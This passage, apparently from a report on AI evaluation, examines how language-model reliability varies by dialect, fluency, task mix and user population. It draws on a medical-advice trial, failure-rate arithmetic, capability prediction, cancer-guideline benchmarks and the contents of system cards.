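| Questions typed into Google | 71.3% → 66.5% | 85.4% → 79.8% | 87.7% → 84.6% |
| Science exam questions | 94.3% → 91.7% | 96.6% → 94.7% | 97.7% → 96.1% |
| Questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | 34.1% → 34.1% | 61.3% → 58.5% | 71.5% → 68.7% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise a much larger reduction, of up to about 20%, which counts only the questions that a model got right in standard English. This score cannot rise, because it leaves out questions that the model gets right only in the dialect. On the 57 subjects, Gemma 2B lost 21.6% of its right answers when the questions were in Singaporean English, but its overall accuracy stayed at 34.1%, so it must have gained about as many as it lost. That accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing between four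 options, and many of its answers were probably close to guesses that any rewording could have changed.

The overall scores can mislead too. For Chicano English, the program altered only 6,772 of the 11,672 questions, and the researchers compared GPT-4o mini's score on those with its score on the full set. The altered questions may have been harder, which could explain why the model seems to do worst in this variety, with a loss of 6.1 points across the 57 subjects. Of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, GPT-4o mini got fewer wrong in Chicano English than in any other variety.

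A few grammar rules caused much of the performance loss. Three had especially large effects: using "it" where standard English has "there", dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all". Where one of these rules applied, it accounted on its own for at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect. Several varieties share these rules, so developers could help many groups of users at once by training a model on a few constructions.

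The program may exaggerate dialect, because it gives extra weight to uncommon features and its rules describe speech, while people may use fewer dialect features when they type. But Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which text written by people in African American English lowered performance more than the program's version did. They also note that their results may not hold for newer or larger models.

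In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 174,000 writing requests that users had sent to chatbots in English or Chinese, such as requests to edit a text or write a story. They had a language model translate Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency. They specified a level from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities from a rubric for marking learners' essays: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 English variants. The researchers ran 34 open-weight models on the same 5,000 variants, and another language model scored the answers on a five-point scale.

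Each extra level in one of the qualities went with an answer score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If every step has the same effect, raising the most influential quality from level 1 to level 4 would add about 0.42 points, as much as making the model 100 times larger. The models mostly did not copy mistakes in spelling or grammar, but a badly organized request or one with a limited vocabulary tended to get an answer with the same weakness. This is a problem for people who use a chatbot to write better English than their own.

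Some of this effect arises because the weaker requests asked for less. At the lowest level of content, the translating model had instructions to make the ideas vague, off-topic or insufficient, and a vague request would get a poor answer even if it were written in perfect English. The judge also had a good translation of the original request for comparison, so it could mark an answer down for missing details that the tested model never received. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones.

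The measurements are also noisy. The fluency scores correlated at only 0.47 with the proficiency levels of the writers of real learner essays, and the quality scores correlated at 0.55 with human ratings. Errors in measuring fluency would normally make its effect look smaller than it is.

FABLE's requests are real, but their imperfect English is artificial. Zhou and colleagues say they did not aim to reproduce every habit of non-native writers, and speakers of other first languages make different mistakes from Chinese speakers. Zhou and colleagues also tested only the first answer. A real user who gets a poor answer can ask again, though having to do so is itself a disadvantage.

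All the prompts in these experiments were in some form of English. A dialect rewrite keeps most of the words of the original question, but a question in Hausa or Quechua would share almost none of them, so the small losses above don't show how the model would perform for users of languages with little written text online. Even some varieties of English are rare in the training data. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. An evaluator testing a less widely written language cannot rely on machine translation alone, because a mistranslated question would make the model look worse than it is. Native speakers would have to write or check the questions and judge the answers. Without such a test, a boundary statement should record the language as "not established".

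### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs with real people asking the questions. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults online and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group had roughly the same demographic mix as the UK population.

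Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of these counted as correct. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

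The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did so 47% of the time, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and an average of 56.3% for the models alone. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

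The comparison with the control group is the most reliable result, because chatbots were assigned at random. The drop from 95% to about a third is harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when working alone, the scoring explains part of the drop.

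Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the information went missing:

| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

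The first loss, about 26 points on average, occurred between the scenario and the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail, and another recommended the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

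The two headache messages came from this trial. The word "suddenly" may have made the difference, since a sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding. But Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes matter so much. A doctor who heard "terrible headache" would normally ask how quickly it came on. Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot will need to do the same, because patients often don't know which symptoms are important.

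The second loss, of at least 34 points, occurred between the model's messages and the person's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small test. Five physicians found clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

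Participants in the trial were healthy people paid £2.25 to work from a written scenario, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about people who are really ill. Someone who is ill can check their own symptoms and has more reason to persist, but may also be frightened or confused. The main figures are also averages over British adults. A group making up a tenth of the participants would have only about 30 people for each chatbot, which is too few to show which users the chatbots served worst.

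### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether these would have predicted the results. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models typically scored above the 60% pass mark. But a model's score on a topic had little relation to how well its users did on that topic, and in several cases a model scored over 80% where its users scored under 20%.

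They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o replaced the participants and played the patient talking to the three chatbots. They instructed it to use everyday language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

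The simulated test was easier than the test with people and also did not rank the scenarios correctly, so an evaluator could not use it to find the weak spots and then correct the overall level. For choosing the level of care, a 10-point rise in the simulated score on a scenario went with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in the human score. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores. Simulated patients were therefore no substitute for people here. A more realistic simulation might do better, but finding out would require comparing it with a trial of real users.

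### Whether newer models would do better

Much stronger models have since replaced the three in the trial. The models alone already named conditions correctly 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much with that task. Choosing the level of care left more room for improvement. A newer model might also ask when the headache started, or finish with one clear recommendation, and either would address a failure the researchers saw in the conversations. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

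Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with members of the public and models from 2026. The closest study is a larger Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to the clinical-trial directory Veeva, it compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and compares both groups with their own first guesses. The results do not seem to have been published yet, but they could show whether the British finding extends to another language and a later model.

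Tests without human users show that newer models are still sensitive to wording. *AusClinBench* (July 2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, included a test of ten models on 15 reworded questions. The least consistent model kept its answer on 10 questions (67%) and the most consistent on 14 (93%). When the researchers ran one model twice on identical questions, 97% of its answers agreed, so random variation probably does not explain most of the changes. The sample is tiny, though, and a changed answer may be an improvement. In a separate test, the researchers challenged correct answers with a single line of disagreement. Most models usually kept their answer, but one abandoned it 20% of the time.

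The format of the answer also affects how well a model scores. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) later gave the same 60 cases to six leading models, which chose an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases to sound more like a patient, four of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with one required answer format than when they answered the same questions in free text.

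The 52% also comes from only four of the 60 cases, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of emergency. The original researchers presented each case in 16 versions, so the figure represents 33 of 64 responses.

None of these results shows whether people do better with a current model than with a search engine. Until someone tests that, a boundary statement should list medical advice to the public as "not established" for these models, even if they answer almost every exam question correctly. Repeating the experiment could be inexpensive. The 1,298 participants were paid £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, on top of platform fees and the time of seven doctors. But the researchers would need new scenarios, because the original ten are public and newer models may have been trained on them.

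## Predicting a frontier model's failures from the tasks a user brings

Two companies can buy the same chatbot and see very different failure rates because their staff use it for different work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, therefore argues that a model has no single reliability. An evaluator can only state how often a particular version will fail for a user with a particular operational profile, which is the user's mix of tasks and conditions. The idea comes from software engineering. Programs don't wear out, so a fault causes a failure only when a user does something that triggers it, and customers can differ greatly in how often they do that.

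Suppose two businesses use a model for three types of task:

| | Failure rate | Estate agent's mix | Accountant's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Contract summaries | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Tax calculations | 30% | 5% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | | 3.05% | 16.7% |

Each overall failure rate is the sum of each task's share multiplied by its failure rate. This gives 0.8 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 3.05% for the estate agent and 0.2 + 1.5 + 15 = 16.7% for the accountant. A benchmark with equal numbers of each task would show a failure rate of 12%, which doesn't match either business's rate.

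Which model is better can also depend on the mix of tasks. A second model with failure rates of 3%, 6% and 12% would fail on 7% of that benchmark, compared with 12% for the first, and would halve the accountant's failures. The estate agent's failure rate would be slightly higher than with the first model, at 3.9%.

Evaluators use the same reweighting when a hospital has a larger share of patients over 80 than the test data did. It assumes that the failure rate for each type of task stays the same. Hospitals know their patients' ages, but few companies have counted how often their staff bring each type of task to a chatbot.

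### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing by purpose. Developers use debug testing to find faults they can fix, and they deliberately favour hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, so its cases have to resemble that use. Zhao places benchmarks made of difficult, hand-picked tasks closer to debug testing.

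The number of faults in a program is a poor predictor of the number of failures. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Results from debug testing can still help estimate reliability if the evaluator knows how the cases were chosen. In a suite of 1,000 tests, with 800 tax calculations and 100 of each of the other two tasks, the first model would fail about 246, or 25%. Weighting the three types by the estate agent's mix would bring the estimate to about 3%, but with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, because most of the estate agent's work is letters and the suite has only 100 of them. If the 1,000 tests followed the estate agent's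 own mix, the margin would be about one percentage point. Weighting cannot account for a type of task that the suite left out.

Zhao illustrates a reliability claim with a customer-support system that answers billing questions. The company accepts the system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as giving wrong billing advice or disclosing private data. In the example, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the system. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give those figures. If the observed rate stayed the same, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound down to 2.5%.

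### Where the sum goes wrong

A company that doesn't know its mix of tasks can only estimate a range for a model's failure rate. In an evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a company's questions resembled the first set and 10% the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%. If the company knows only that the harder kind makes up between 10% and 30% of its questions, it can expect a failure rate between about 13% and 20%.

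Task types can hide variation, since people word the same request differently. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. That maximum does not show how often real users choose the formats that do badly, but an evaluator who tests only one format could greatly misjudge the model's accuracy.

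The margins of error above also assume that the tests are independent, but turns in a conversation aren't, because a misunderstanding in the first answer often spoils the next few. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 answers from 100 conversations of ten turns each, and answers in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 answers then carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, which nearly doubles the margin of error. The failure rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts turns or conversations. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of failure, nearly 10% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one failure.

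Evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers, and when failures are rare, even a fairly good judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures but also marks 5% of good answers as failures. The estate agent's 3.05% failure rate would then look like 7.6%, however many tests the evaluator ran. The evaluator can correct for the judge's errors by having human experts audit a sample to measure them, but the corrected estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in the audit. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of good answers but the audit finds 6%, the corrected failure rate drops to 1.9%.

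All of this applies to one version of the system. A new model, a changed system prompt or a different document search can alter the failure rates, and vendors sometimes make these changes without telling the customer. A reliability claim should therefore include the version tested and a list of changes that would require a new test. Zhao also excludes attackers from the sum, since they choose whatever input is most likely to work.

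Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the whole framework and that the billing figures are invented. The arithmetic is sound, and engineers have long used it for other software. Researchers have yet to show that they can measure the mix and the judge's errors well enough for a chatbot's predicted failure rate to match the rate its users later see.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

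People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so evaluators also need to predict how it will do on tasks that nobody has tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) does this by describing tasks and models on the same scales. Sixteen of its 18 rubrics cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, and branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each task from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing can raise a model's score on multiple-choice questions.

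The researchers then ran 15 models on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail, because the task requires more of the second ability than the model has. A model that scores 4 on quantitative reasoning gets only about half of level-4 problems right, so a company that tolerates 15% errors would have to use it only for easier ones.

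For the actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model that takes a question's 19 ratings and returns a probability of success. They compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question, one of them a fine-tuned language model and the other based on averages of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). They tested all three on questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table shows each predictor's AUROC for ranking questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong:

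| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but did better on unfamiliar ones. The word vectors' predictions worsened the most on unfamiliar tasks, and were no better than chance on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model took 300 hours to train on a GPU for each model it predicted, while the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip.

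These averages hide a worrying drop for o1, the strongest model in the study and one that reasons at length before it answers. On new benchmarks, the predictor's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's larger drop to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the predictor few of o1's failures to learn from. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the same battery would presumably contain even fewer of their failures. Someone would have to add harder tasks, which the scales can accommodate.

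The forecasts were better calibrated than the rankings might suggest. On new benchmarks, predicted and observed success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 1.5 points for o1. A company could therefore estimate its overall failure rate without Zhao's table of task types, by having a sample of its own tasks rated and averaging the predicted failure rates. If the limit is a 15% failure rate, an error of 4 points is tolerable when the forecast is 5%, but not when it is 12%.

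Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in Nature, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version, the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of forecasts that were right. The 0.75 for new benchmarks is the better guide for a user whose work doesn't resemble any of the tests.

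Ability ratings also leave out a model's tendencies. Two models with the same knowledge can fail differently if one tends to decline questions it could answer correctly and the other confidently answers questions beyond its knowledge. A follow-up, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), measures these tendencies and adds them to the predictor's inputs alongside the ability ratings.

### Using a model only where it is predictable

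A company can use a mediocre model safely if it can predict which tasks the model will get wrong. Suppose one chatbot gets 80% of tasks right and its errors are random. Another gets only 70% right, but a predictor can pick out half of the tasks, and the chatbot gets 96% of those right. A company that tolerates a 5% error rate could give the second chatbot that half of its work, but couldn't give the first chatbot any.

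*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. It scores a model together with an assessor, which estimates the model's probability of success on each task. The system rejects tasks whose probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold normally makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. The main score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call the predictably valid region, is the largest share of tasks the pair can accept while keeping errors under 5%, 10% or 20%. It is in effect an estimate of the competence boundary across tasks instead of patients.

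The assessor must make its forecast without seeing the model's answer. This avoids running the model on tasks it will fail and prevents a persuasive wrong answer from swaying the forecast. People barely beat random guessing at predicting when GPT-4 would be right, according to earlier work that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite.

*PredictaBoard* tests assessors on unfamiliar material. Developers train them on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 11,383 questions on academic subjects. *PredictaBoard* then scores them on unseen MMLU-Pro questions and on 5,761 questions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench-Hard. It includes results for 41 models or versions of models, mostly open-weight.

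Even a modest fall in AUROC on new material can remove most of the usable region. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, as o1 was in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and a company tolerates 5% errors. The company could accept about two thirds of its tasks with an AUROC of 0.85, the figure for o1 on familiar tasks, but only about a fifth with the 0.71 found on new benchmarks. These estimates assume that the assessor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, so the exact shares would differ in practice. The company would also need labelled examples of the new tasks to set the threshold correctly.

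### Cancer questions that nine models missed

Some tasks may be beyond every available model, in which case switching models won't help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, looked for such tasks in cancer care. In May 2026 they gave 2,005 questions to nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most questions came from the treatment guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, and the rest from published case reports on colorectal cancer.

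| | Questions | Answered correctly by none of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1,586 | 35.7% |
| Case reports | 419 | 66.4% |
| All | 2,005 | 42.1% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the case-report figure needs careful interpretation. The answer marked correct is the treatment the patient's doctors gave, and doctors tend to publish cases because they are unusual, so a model could be marked wrong for recommending the standard treatment. Because a model that gives a wrong answer may still know the guidelines, the 35.7% is the better measure of failure.

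Even that figure depends on strict marking. A program marked each answer correct, partial or incorrect by comparing it with the expected wording. A question counted as unsolved if none of the nine models got "correct", so overlooking a single correct answer could put it in the wrong category. When two oncologists checked a sample of the marks, one would have raised about 3% of the partial marks to correct and the other 9%. If 9% of partial marks should have been "correct", and these errors were independent, 57% of the questions on which all nine models got "partial" would have at least one correct answer (1 − 0.91⁹).

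That is surely too high. Models that give similar answers to a question would be mismarked together, and answers to the unsolved questions averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content. But Zhang and colleagues defend their headline claim by noting that the oncologists agreed with all nine "incorrect" marks in the sample, even though 481 of the 845 unsolved questions had received only partial marks. Their check of the expected answers is stronger for the guidelines than for the case reports. Two other oncologists both judged the expected answer wrong for only 2 of 80 unsolved questions, but just three of the 80 came from case reports.

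The differences between kinds of question are too large for marking alone to explain easily. The share of questions that no model solved was 77% when a patient had to move to another part of the same guideline, 65% when the model first had to choose the right pathway, and 22% when it had to choose between treatments permitted at the same point. A hospital could use these figures to draw a rough first boundary, letting a model compare permitted treatments under supervision and leaving the choice of pathway to doctors. Supervision would be essential, since even the best model got only half of the questions about choosing between permitted treatments right.

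The operational profile matters here too, because which model does better depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.5 by 50% to 40% at choosing between permitted treatments, but GPT-5.5 won by 36% to 17% at naming the evidence needed to decide between pathways. The benchmark has 920 questions of the first kind and 69 of the second. That mix results from how the researchers' software turned guidelines into questions, and a clinic's mix may differ.

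Buying all nine models would not be enough for a hospital to solve the remaining 57.9% of questions, because it would have to know which model's answer to trust each time. The best model alone solved 34.2%.

### Near-equal scores and unequal work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared them and four other models on Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, a substantial difference on this employer's work that the index did not show.

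A month earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round of the project, whose tasks include graphic design and planning research, and both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Their general index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). So of two pairs of models with similar index scores, one had no gap in performance and the other had a gap of 17 points, and a buyer could not have told from the index which was which.

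Breaking the index down by subject helps a little. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A firm that mostly writes software could give software engineering more weight. But no subject score covers graphic design at Epoch, which has its own house style and editors.

The 17-point gap is in the average share of marks on one small organisation's tasks, so it doesn't translate into a failure rate. It would disappear if Epoch judged only by its own standard, because none of the six models met that standard on any task. In a boundary statement written for "work we would accept from an employee", both models would fail. The gap would matter to a manager who wanted a first draft for somebody else to finish.

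### Whether models recognise their own limits

This forecasting would be unnecessary if a model declined every task it was about to get wrong. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined the rest (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The rate of wrong answers on this measure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

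Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000. If one guesses at Astra's rate, it would add 236 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers a user received would be false. If the other guesses at Argon's rate, it would add 16, so under 3% would be false. Real models also differ in how much they know. A model can also lower its guessing rate by refusing whenever it is slightly unsure, but it would then refuse some questions it would have answered correctly.

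A model that holds back when it is unsure of a fact may not do the same when it has to make a decision. In about 84% of the guideline questions set by Zhang and colleagues, the right response was to ask for more information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped for lack of evidence 155 times, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, stopped only four times. The newer model committed too early more often, and its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 15.8%. A hospital that had approved the older version and accepted the update automatically would have received a worse system.

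Developers can also ask a model to estimate its chance of solving a task before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most did better than chance at predicting which ones. Predicting which tasks it will solve is more useful than predicting how many, because a company can learn to discount the estimates of a model that claims 90% and achieves 70%, but it can't use estimates that are unrelated to success.

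Models may contain more information about their limits than their answers show. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, before it has written anything, to predict whether it will succeed at a mathematics or programming problem. Some guessing might therefore come from training that rewards answering over admitting ignorance. If so, further training could reduce it.

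*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose between solving a problem itself and passing it to a stronger system. The skill carried over to some domains and datasets outside the training data. The most capable models have no stronger system to pass problems to, so a company would need people who can take over. It would also have to check a sample of the problems the model kept, since nobody would otherwise look at them.

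## What developers disclose about a model's limits, and what they could

A clinic can't count on a model to decline work it will get wrong, so someone has to tell the clinic where the model fails. The documents published with medical devices and frontier models provide some of this information, but developers write most of them to establish something else, such as whether a device resembles one already on the market or whether a chatbot could help somebody build a weapon.

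### Trials of medical devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Lunde compiled the list of devices from the FDA's database and a radiology catalogue, then searched a clinical trial registry and an index of medical papers for each one.

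| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the devices with trials offer little evidence about subgroups. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses. They often excluded vulnerable people. Lunde adds that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so a device can reach hospitals in poorer countries without being tested on patients there.

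The search could have missed trials that a company registered in another country or under an earlier product name. If it missed two out of every three, the true share would still be only 7.5%. A bigger limitation is that Lunde counted only prospective trials. This excludes breakdowns of old records, such as the one Oberije and colleagues made of British mammograms, even though they can reveal a good deal about where a model works. The count also doesn't show how many of the summaries published with cleared devices give results by age, sex or race.

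### Reporting formats and legal duties

Researchers have proposed many formats for describing a model's limits. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI in a search that ran to February 2026. Only 11.4% met the review's standard for rigour, which required validation on independent outside data and attention to the validation study's design. Only 15.9% covered predictive values or calibration.

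The review rates a framework as inadequate if it accepts internal validation alone, but *Targeted validation* argues that internal validation can be enough when the data represent the target population. The review's three validation criteria did not include subgroup performance, so its percentages do not show how many frameworks call for results by subgroup.

Several of the best-known guidelines for documenting models and datasets cover differences between groups. A team led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that list a model's intended and unsuitable uses and give its results by group, including combinations such as age and sex. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for papers about medical prediction models, includes reporting performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for key subgroups. Under the STANDING Together recommendations,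 people who compile a health dataset should document who is in it and who is missing, and people who use it should identify groups that a model might serve badly.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that makers of AI-enabled devices submit results for relevant subgroups. The draft includes an example of a model card. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so a maker can satisfy the regulator another way.

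The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further by requiring makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve. These systems include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The Act originally applied this duty to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest, so buyers will need to check which date is in force.

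A clinic that adopts a general-purpose chatbot may find that no supplier has to give it these figures, because the duty depends on the purpose the maker intended. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the maker's duties. Makers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, but this is much less detailed than results for each group of patients.

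### What system cards for frontier models cover

OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

Developers report their tests in system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days apart in September. These are their sections on users, languages and health:

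| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Two multilingual benchmarks | No separate section in chapters 1 to 9 |
| Young people | Child safety | Safe answers for users under 18 |
| Health | HealthBench and HealthBench Professional | HealthBench |
| Mental health | Suicide and self-harm; disordered eating | Conversations with simulated users |
| Social groups | Stereotypes in answers to questions; political even-handedness | No separate section in chapters 1 to 9 |

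This is less of a breakdown by subpopulation than it looks. A test of safe answers for teenagers checks whether a reply is suitable for a 15-year-old, not whether the model understands 15-year-olds as well as it understands adults. The stereotype benchmark contains questions *about* people from different groups. A model could pass it and still give worse answers *to* people from those groups, for instance because they word their questions differently.

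HealthBench scores a model's replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors. This is closer to real use than a licensing exam, but it doesn't measure what the person does after reading the reply. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, much of the useful information was lost at that stage.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's output quality varies by language, but the two language benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, and exam scores poorly predicted how well users did in the British trial. The healthcare and language results together fill about three of the card's more than 200 pages, while the chapter on the model's own welfare fills 27. Page counts are a crude measure, but a clinic would find little in the card about the kinds of patients it treats.

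The system cards concentrate on severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities immediately after its introductory sections. The laws on frontier models have a similar focus. Anthropic describes its compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice as procedures for assessing systemic risk.

Developers do test particular users on particular tasks when they worry about a severe risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the card for Anthropic's November model, which reports two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the second, 14 of 16 said the same. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature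 review and computational analysis but poor at judging how novel an idea was. This is close to a boundary statement because it names the users, the tasks, a strength and a weakness. A developer could describe how well a model helps nurses sort patients' messages in the same way.

### Which model is answering

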